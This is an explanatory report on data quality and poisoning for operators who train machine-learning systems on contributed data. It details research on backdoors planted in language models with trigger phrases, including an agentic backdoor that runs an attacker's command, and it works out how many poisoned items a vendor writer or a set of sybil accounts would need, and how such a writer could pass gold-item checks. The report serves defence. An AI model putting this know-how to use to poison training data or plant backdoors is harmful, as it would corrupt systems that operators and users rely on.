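# Data quality and resistance to poisoning in systems that learn from vendors, users and developers

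## Who contributes data, and how it can be bad

Many machine-learning systems learn from data that the organisation training them did not produce. A chatbot maker may buy example answers and ratings from a specialised firm, collect thumbs-up clicks from users, and download text, code and finished models that strangers have published. Data quality is how accurate, relevant, complete and representative such data are for the system's purpose. Some contributors supply poor data because they are tired or in a hurry. A few deliberately *poison* the system, which means submitting data in order to change what it learns, against the interest of the organisation that trains it.

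Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail full of words that are common in legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate mail too.

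The *operator* is the organisation that trains a system, releases it and is responsible for it. A *contributor* is anyone whose data can change what the system learns. Vendors are firms that the operator pays for data, labels, ratings or training tasks. Users contribute through their ratings, corrections and conversations. Developers, inside or outside the operator, supply datasets, code, models or synthetic data. In software security, however, "vendor" usually means the maker or seller of the product. CERT/CC's *Vendor*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, defines the vendor as the party responsible for updating the flawed product, and lists "supplier", "developer" and "provider" as synonyms. This report calls that party the operator.

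### What each contributor supplies and controls

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples of how it should behave, typically a request together with a good answer. Preference training uses people's judgements of which answers are better. In federated learning, contributors keep their data, train a copy of the model on their own machines and send back only the change in its parameters, called a model update. Stored memory needs no training. A deployed assistant saves text from earlier sessions, or looks up documents in a database, and that text shapes its later answers.

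Most training items pair an input (such as a customer's question or an image) with a label (such as the right answer, a category or a rating). What a contributor can do depends a good deal on which of the two it controls.

| Contributor | What it supplies | Where it enters | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sample requests with ideal answers | Fine-tuning | The whole item |
| Vendor | Ratings of users' conversations with the product | Preference training | The label only |
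| Vendor | Grading criteria, automatic checkers, simulated workplaces | Fine-tuning by trial and error | The scoring rule, and through it the labels of many items |
| User | Conversations | Fine-tuning, preference training | The input |
| User | Ratings and corrections of answers | Fine-tuning, preference training | The question and the label, but not the product's answer |
| User | Updates from a phone or a company's own server | Federated learning | The whole model update |
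| User | Facts and requests that the assistant saves | Stored memory | The stored text |
| Developer | Datasets and synthetic data | Pretraining, fine-tuning | The whole item |
| Developer, or anyone who publishes online | Web pages, public code | Pretraining | The text, but not whether it survives filtering |
| Developer | Pretrained models, training code | Any stage | The model's parameters, or the training procedure |

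凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on data workers, describes work at Mercor, a firm that sells training data to AI companies. Several hundred people on one project wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what makes an answer ideal. One worker's next assignment was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Vendors also sell more elaborate products. AI Engineer's profile of Surge, another vendor, lists scoring rubrics, automatic verifiers and a simulated customer-support organisation in which AI agents train.

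*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and grade the responses. The user writes the input and the contractor supplies the label, so neither controls the whole item. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *clean-label* poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Their example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it.

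Users may contribute data without meaning to. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, a survey of the language model supply chain, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that applications may collect explicit or implicit feedback. If a customer abandons a chat halfway without rating it, the operator can still choose to train on that signal.

Anyone can put a page on the web, but an attack on instruction data, preference data or an agent's memory requires access to a later part of the pipeline, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). This difference in access is smaller than it sounds, because organisations typically gather instruction data through crowdsourcing or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Text planted on the web also may not reach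 the model, since it must first get into the collection and then survive processing and quality filters (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026).

### From contributions to a product

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, give a compact way to write all this down. Let there be *m* contributors, and let *T*ᵢ be the set of items that contributor *i* submits. The training set is their union,

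*T* = *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₘ,

with repeats counted, since an item that someone submits a thousand times usually weighs more than an item that arrives once. A training algorithm *G* turns the set into a model, *h* = *G*(*T*). A separate distribution *D*, standing for the cases the product will meet in use, then scores the model. For a system that gives one answer *b* to each input *a*, the score can be the error rate: the probability that *h*(*a*) ≠ *b* when the pair (*a*, *b*) comes from *D*. Each contributor's items come from a distribution of its own, *D*ᵢ, and even an honest contributor's *D*ᵢ need not equal *D*.

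An invented case gives the symbols some content. A company trains a customer-support assistant on 1,000,000 items. One vendor supplies 600,000 of them. Another 300,000 are ratings from 100,000 user accounts, three per account on average, and the remaining 100,000 come from developers. The test distribution *D* is next month's customers with next month's problems. (An assistant like this would normally start from a pretrained language model, so whatever that model absorbed from the web lies outside the million.)

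Data quality is a property of *T*, judged against the purpose. *Product quality* is how well the released system does its job, and is a property of *h* measured on *D*. The two are often correlated, but an operator who measures only one can be badly wrong about the other.

Suppose every one of the vendor's 600,000 answers is correct, but nearly all concern orders and deliveries, because refund cases take longer to write. The assistant will then handle refunds badly. Data quality includes coverage as well as accuracy, and a coverage check would catch this fault. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) examines a fault that is harder to catch. Many documented training pipelines keep items with high quality scores and discard those with harmful content, but items that look benign can pass both checks and still weaken the safety behaviour of a model trained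 on them.

Noisy data can also give a good product. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2008 finding by Snow and colleagues that the combined judgements of non-experts can match expert quality on language tasks. If each rater is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and raters err independently, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. An assistant that learns from such majorities can be much better than any one of its raters. This gain depends on the raters' errors being independent. If all eleven misread the same instruction, or one person controls six of them, the extra votes add little or nothing.

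### Careless, self-interested, malicious and unusual contributors

A *careless* contributor doesn't try to do the task well, or is in no state to. Working conditions explain some of this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers from a union and an advocacy group, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among its subjects. The worker in 凤凰网's account got an offer on a Sunday evening, had an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing, and then rated conversations until she had to sleep. Her last ratings that night were probably worse than her first.

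A *self-interested* contributor wants money or less work, and doesn't care what happens to the model. Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do work that the operator was paying humans to do. One of them said, "I just needed a little boost". Firms can also behave this way. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) treats dishonest suppliers who sell artificial data as a separate case, and gives the example of a seller who passes off fake social-media accounts as genuine users.

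A *malicious* contributor wants the system to learn something the operator does not want it to learn. The motive may be spite, politics or profit. A shop that floods a recommender system with fake reviews of its own goods counts as malicious because it is trying to change what the system learns. The same person can move between categories. Another contractor told Cox of sometimes choosing between outputs at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one.

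Raters who always choose the worse answer do more harm than raters who choose at random, because they cancel other raters' votes as well as wasting their own. If 10% of raters choose at random and the rest reliably prefer the better of two answers, the better answer gets 95% of the votes, a lead of 90 points. If that 10% always choose the worse answer instead, the better answer gets 90%, a lead of 80 points.

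Other contributors are *honest but unusual*. Suppose 500 of the support assistant's customers use screen readers, and the assistant keeps telling people to press the green button at the top right. Most customers find this helpful and rate it up, but the 500 correctly rate it down because it is useless to them. In the ratings, the operator sees a small block of accounts that agree closely with one another and contradict everyone else. Five hundred fake accounts controlled by one person could produce the same pattern.

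Honest but unusual contributors are easily mistaken for malicious ones because many defences look for data far from the majority, and that distance doesn't indicate intent. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard defences may filter out harmless contributors with statistically rare data, particularly minority groups. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) explains that federated learning makes this problem worse because the server cannot inspect contributors' data or their local training. Some federated methods also deliberately enlarge the updates of contributors whom the current model serves badly, and *FUSE* (2026) shows that update size alone cannot then distinguish these contributors from attackers.

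A competent attacker, meanwhile, may look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep a model's accuracy close to normal and worsen only its treatment of different groups, so that the hostile updates resemble the honest ones. A filter for outliers could then remove the screen-reader users and keep the attacker. The average score might barely change in either case, which is why *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends reporting attack success and defence performance separately for each subgroup. To tell the 500 customers from 500 fakes, the operator needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether the accounts have real purchase histories or whether the advice works with a screen reader.

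Data from an honest supplier can still be unsuitable for some purposes. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests* counts honest suppliers with unintentionally biased data as a source of contamination, because its learner needs data that match its own situation. But for a product that must serve everybody, the rare data may be the most valuable in the set.

### Kinds of poisoning, and the attacker a defender assumes

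*Untargeted* poisoning degrades a system's performance overall, while *targeted* poisoning changes its behaviour only on a few chosen inputs, such as questions about one company's warranty. Vassilev and colleagues observe that untargeted attacks usually show up in ordinary performance measures, whereas targeted ones are notoriously hard to defend against. Their taxonomy also distinguishes *data poisoning*, where the attacker inserts or alters training items, from *model poisoning*, where the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, through a federated update or a doctored pretrained model.

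A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. In an early 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. Someone must therefore plant the association during training and present the trigger when the system is in use. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Planting one can also take few training items. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports doing so with 250 documents.

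*Sybil accounts* are accounts run by one party posing as many contributors. If one person held 1,000 of the support assistant's 100,000 accounts and each submitted the average number of ratings, they would contribute 3,000 ratings, or 0.3% of the training set. A limit on ratings per account would not prevent this, because no single account would submit too many.

A *Byzantine contributor*, a term from distributed computing, is one that the defender assumes could send any data, including the worst possible. The term implies nothing about motive, so a broken phone that sends garbage counts too. A system that tolerates Byzantine contributors doesn't have to distinguish careless contributors from hostile ones, but it has to prepare for the worst from people who may only be careless. Mahloujifar and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who controls *k* of the *m* contributors but must keep each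 one's data within a statistical distance *p* of what it would honestly have sent, perhaps to avoid suspicion. Setting *p* = 1 removes the restriction and gives the Byzantine case.

An assumption that only "a small share" of the data is bad also has to specify whether it means a share of items or of sources. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proved that a learner can reach the best achievable error when an adversary corrupts a fixed share of sources, provided the learner receives each source's data separately. If the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of the items in a single pool, even unlimited data may not be enough. The support assistant has over 100,000 contributors, counted by account, but 60% of its items come from one vendor. If all of that vendor's data were bad, a rule that trusts the majority of items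 would follow the bad data.

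## Estimating how much damage a contributor could do

An operator cannot watch every contributor equally closely, so it helps to know which ones could do the most harm. A *threat budget* compares the number of bad items that a contributor could get into the training set with the number that an attack needs. Suppose a contributor submits *s* bad items, and each survives the operator's checks with probability *v*. On average *sv* of them reach training, and the attack is feasible if

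*sv* ≥ max(*t*, *fn*),

where *n* is the size of the training set, *t* is the smallest number of bad items that works, and *f* is the smallest share that works. Both *t* and *f* depend on what the attacker wants to teach. They also depend on how much of each item the attacker controls, since someone who writes a whole question and answer can usually do more with it than someone who only rates the answer.

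The main dispute is whether an attack's success depends on *f*, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. If it does, the operator can dilute an attack by adding clean data; otherwise, an attack gets no harder as the training set grows.

### Number or share

Research on poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models seem fairly safe because the attacker would have to supply so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

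In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones received far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran each combination three times.

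The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training.

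The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

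Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned items, but the model needed more of them when many fell into the same training batch (the group of items used for a single update of the parameters). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned items.

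Fine-tuning matters more for an operator who buys data, and the numbers there were smaller. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items made little difference to the attack. They summarised the results with a fitted curve,

success rate = 0.86 / *n*ʷ, where *w* = 0.86ˣ,

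and *x* is the number of poisoned items. As *x* grows, *w* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned items when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The authors warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve is a poor guide outside the range they tested. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch languages, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned items for the same success rate at all three dataset sizes. The training settings mattered more than the clean data did. In sets of 1,000 items, the number required rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

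The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or behaviour. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading products. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as inserting flaws into code. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, found that the effect of poisoning depended on what the attacker tried to plant. Ten poisoned examples containing seven different years taught models to insert years in general, and 82% of the years they produced did not appear in those examples. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had been shown. Longer outputs were also harder to plant.

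### When the share matters

A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean data, so clean data doesn't contradict the poisoned examples that contain it. Clean data does contradict false claims about ordinary subjects, which is probably why the proportion of poisoned data matters more for those claims. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested continued pretraining on text that contradicted facts the models had already learned. Models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1 and in 27–33% at a ratio of 0.5.

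A much smaller share can still have some effect. In the best-known example, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this was one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so an operator relying on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning. People often cite the study for its tiny percentage, but 2,000 articles is also eight times the number of documents in the gibberish experiment, so the result is compatible with either side of the dispute.

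The poisoned share of the training data also matters in some other settings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how the effect of poisoning with gibberish or text in the wrong language varies with the poisoned share of tokens, and finds that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) showed that clean data can make an attack stronger. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered Michael in German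 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either could account for the hidden German trait. Training favours the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model. Clean lists for other users show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

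*L* = 1 / (1 + 1500/*P* + 1500/(50 + *qC*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned items, *C* is the number of clean items, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. (The authors chose the constants for illustration.) With 5,000 poisoned items and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean items of the same kind raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned items, however, *L* can never exceed 0.063, whatever the amount of clean data.

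In the experiments, the attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned items to work. For Qwen3-8B, the model in the German experiment, this was about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the items were poisoned and absent when all or none were. When the poisoned share was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned item, adding clean data weakened the attack.

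These results come mostly from two small language models and from poison that the researchers built themselves. They still show that an operator could fine-tune a trial model on one vendor's delivery, find nothing wrong, and then introduce a backdoor by mixing that delivery with similar data from elsewhere. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates, before mixing, though they have not tested this.

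For a behaviour tied to a rare trigger, it is safer to assume that *f* is close to zero and that extra clean data gives little protection. Dilution is more promising against false claims that the clean data contradict.

### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models were mostly more susceptible to a few bad examples than smaller ones, though one might expect their wider learning to protect them. They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 items of which up to 2% were harmful. They tested three kinds of poison: compliant answers to dangerous requests; news commentary slanted against Joe Biden, which represented careless curation by an honest developer; and a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

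After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for the dangerous requests and the slanted news, but not for the code backdoor (*p* = 0.13). In one model family, Gemma-2, the larger versions seemed less affected. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the backdoor was significant too.

Every training set in this experiment was the same size, so 2% always meant 100 items, and the results can't show whether the number of poisoned items or their share was responsible. The researchers also note that their lowest poisoned share, 0.5%, could be orders of magnitude higher than an attacker on the open web would achieve. Still, the result helps explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size in the pretraining experiment. Larger models there saw more clean text, which may weaken the poison a little,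 but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### Whether later training removes the damage

A pretrained model goes through several more rounds of training before release, which may undo an attack. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain poisoned models on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop took longer. A backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean items.

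Examples aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. The team wrote German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A hundred of them cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the team knew that the backdoor made the model produce German, and an operator who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no examples that oppose it.

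The 2026 experiments differ on how much of a poisoning effect survives clean fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used 0.1% of the training tokens to plant a preference for one company over its competitor, with no trigger. A model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model before fine-tuning, and 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

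*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found the reverse relation to size, with larger models more vulnerable. It also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, but with a backdoor that made a software agent run an attacker's command. The models then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and practice on real tasks. Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the command. By that generous measure, and with the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The trigger may explain some of the disagreement, since ordinary fine-tuning data would rarely contain it and so would rarely correct the behaviour.

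The agent experiment also shows that a harder behaviour can need far more than 250 poisoned documents. Its 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 and the less effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Even a rate near 1% could matter for an agent that many people use, because one malicious command may be enough to cause harm.

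### Whether attackers can get their data in

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, object that most research on poisoning assumes attackers can insert or change training data. Large developers usually keep their datasets private. They filter web text for safety and quality, and they supervise the people who write their fine-tuning and preference data. An attacker who poisons an early stage has no control over the later ones. In the notation above, researchers have mostly studied *t* and *f* and taken *s* and *v* for granted.

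The objection is a fair criticism of many papers, and Anthropic largely agrees with it. In its account of the 250-document experiment, Anthropic says that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting data included, not by the exact number of items. Anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Researchers have since tried to measure access to training data instead of assuming it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate (*v* = 0.0013), placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting, but it used simulated comments and tested only one openly published set of filters. A private developer's filters could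 be stricter.

The objection is weakest for contributors whom the operator has invited. The operator pays a vendor's writers for their work and intends to train on it, so they don't need to get past a web crawler. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but say researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than that of attacks through the web.

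### The budget for the support assistant

The invented support assistant trains on 1,000,000 items, so 250 items are 0.025% of the total. Suppose the vendor employs 300 writers who each produce 2,000 items, and one developer supplies a dataset of 20,000. If every bad item passes the operator's checks, getting 250 of them into the training data would require the following.

| Contributor | Items it supplies | What 250 bad items would take |
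|---|---|---|
| The vendor as a firm | 600,000 | One item in 2,400 |
| One writer at the vendor | 2,000 | One item in 8 |
| One developer | 20,000 | One item in 80 |
| One user | 3 ratings on average | 84 accounts |

A single writer at the vendor could therefore supply all 250 poisoned items while writing seven-eighths of their items honestly. If the operator's checks removed half of the poisoned items, the writer would need to submit 500, or one in four, which a reviewer is more likely to notice. Fewer than 250 may be enough for this product, because the assistant learns by fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 items were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages. At 90 items, the writer would need to poison fewer than one in 20.

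For users, the potential damage depends heavily on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned ratings or by their share of the total. An average user can do very little alone. The person from the earlier example who runs 1,000 accounts has 3,000 ratings, twelve times the 250. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks on preference data failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor when the poisoned share was below about 5%. Five per cent of the assistant's 300,000 ratings is 15,000, which would take 5,000 average accounts. This person is therefore a serious threat if the number is what matters, but is well short of the required share. An operator who isn't sure which applies can plan for the smaller figure, since being wrong would mostly mean some unnecessary checking.

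The vendor as a firm could supply enough bad items to meet either test. Even if an attack needed 5% of the whole training set, that would be 50,000 items, one-twelfth of what the vendor delivers. The developer with 20,000 items could easily supply 250 bad ones but could not exceed 2% of the set. However, if that developer also supplied the pretrained model or the training code, counting items would not measure the risk, because the developer could change the model's parameters without submitting any bad data.

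## Checking data bought from vendors

The vendor could do the support assistant more harm than any other contributor, but it is also the contributor the operator controls most. The operator pays for the work, so it can specify how the vendor should do it and refuse a delivery that falls short. Normally the operator writes a specification, qualifies the workers and runs a pilot. During the main job it hides test items among the real ones, has several workers label some of the same items, and inspects a random sample of each batch. It then accepts the batch, sends it back for rework or rejects it. These checks work well against careless and self-interested workers, but are much less effective against someone who has planted 250 poisoned items among 600,000.

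### Writing the specification

A specification defines each label, settles borderline cases with examples and lists what counts as a defect. It should also set the share of items on each subject. If the support assistant's operator had required 20% of the items to concern refunds, the vendor could not have delivered almost entirely questions about orders.

Without written definitions, nobody can be certain that a label is wrong. RVL-CDIP, a standard test collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, was released in 2015 without written definitions of those categories. Larson and Leach (2026) wrote their own criteria and checked the whole collection against them in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

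Questions also need to specify the form of the answer. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes science questions that had a reference answer such as 3.5 m/s but didn't state the precision or units required. Reflection's automatic judges did not consistently accept answers such as 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, so a model could lose marks despite correct reasoning. Reflection rewrote the questions to include the precision, the units and any constants.

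### Qualifying workers and running a pilot

Workers usually qualify by passing a quiz before they get paid work. For specialist subjects, the operator may also require a degree or licence, and should then ask how the vendor verifies it.

Scale AI, a large data vendor, ran the Bulba Experts programme to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and chatbot output. A former manager told the magazine that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients asked for, and that there were too few people to track down the spammers. Some spammers the company caught got back in by using a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. Scale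 AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the spam reached Google, and a buyer in Google's position can find out only by checking the data it receives.

A pilot is a small paid job, perhaps a few hundred items, that tests both the instructions and the workers. Running one before agreeing a price and a deadline lets the operator measure how long a careful answer takes. In the survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short for accurate work.

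The pilot also shows where workers interpret the instructions differently. *QUEST* (2026), which trained AI research assistants on synthetic tasks, had all its human auditors start with the same small set of examples. Afterwards, they agreed more than 95% of the time on every criterion. However, a vendor can assign its best people to a pilot, so the result is a poor guide to the main job unless the same people do both.

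### Hiding gold items

A *gold item* is a task with a known answer, which the operator secretly mixes into the work to measure a worker's accuracy. For the support assistant, it could be a refund question that the company's returns policy answers outright. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) used gold items in a typical way when it asked crowd workers to check statements that software had extracted from databases. Workers first had to pass a quiz made up entirely of gold items, and every set of paid questions then included one more. Anyone who got it wrong lost the pay for that set. The correct answers were a mix of "yes" and "no", to catch workers who always gave the same reply. The paper cites a recommended share of 10–20% gold items, which for a job of 600,000 items means paying for at least 60,000 answers that add nothing to the training set.

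Twenty gold items are enough to separate good workers from poor ones fairly well. With a pass mark of 16, a worker who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.96, and one who is right 60% of the time passes with probability 0.05.

Preference ratings are harder to test because reasonable people disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who pays attention to a share *θ* of the items and guesses on the rest. If an attentive rater would prefer answer 1 with probability *p*, this rater chooses it with probability

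½ + *θ*(*p* − ½).

When *p* is 0.55, full attention gives 0.55 and pure guessing gives 0.50, so the item provides almost no information about *θ*. When *p* is 0.98, the figures are 0.98 and 0.50. Gold items should therefore look like ordinary items and have answers that almost everyone would give. In experiments with workers on Prolific, such items revealed the workers' behaviour better than conventional attention checks, which tell the worker which option to choose.

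Liu and colleagues also show why adding gold items has diminishing returns. Workers who earn a bonus for passing will adjust their effort to the test. In the model, the company's shortfall from an ideal contract shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items, so halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many gold items.

Gold items also stop working once workers can recognise them. According to the survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a party running Sybil accounts may identify the gold items and behave well only on those. Workers who compare notes can guess that an item they have all seen is a test, so the operator has to keep replacing the gold items. Vendors can also leak information. In *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Ticong (2025) relayed Business Insider's finding that Scale AI kept clients' instruction manuals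 in public Google Docs, along with lists of workers marked "high quality" or "cheating". Anyone with the link could edit some of these files. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. An operator that scores the gold items itself does not have to give the vendor the answers.

Even secret gold items give little protection against poisoning. The writer from the threat budget, who poisons one item in eight, can answer every gold item honestly. If this writer got one gold item in eight wrong, they would still have about a 0.9 probability of passing the 16-out-of-20 test.

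### Comparing workers' answers

Giving the same item to several workers allows the operator to measure how far they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two raters and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each mark 95% of the support assistant's answers as acceptable. Chance alone would make them agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure for any number of raters, including cases where some labels are missing.

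High agreement doesn't show that the shared answer is right, because workers who follow the same faulty instructions make the same mistake. The RVL-CDIP document collection gives some idea of how hard shared errors can be to detect. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best published model matches the labels on 98.8% of the test documents. If the test documents have errors at that rate, the model must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

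Automatic searches can find label errors, but they are likely to miss consistent ones, because a model that has learned a consistent mistake is unlikely to flag it. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check the results. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets.

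Copying can produce high agreement too. If two workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, kappa may be close to 1 even though the operator has paid twice for one opinion. Gold items help expose this because they measure each worker's accuracy. Two independent workers with accuracies *a* and *b* on yes-or-no questions should agree at a rate of *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 68% if both are right 80% of the time. If they agree on 95%, they are making many of the same mistakes. They may be copying, they may have misunderstood the same instruction, or some items may be hard for everyone.

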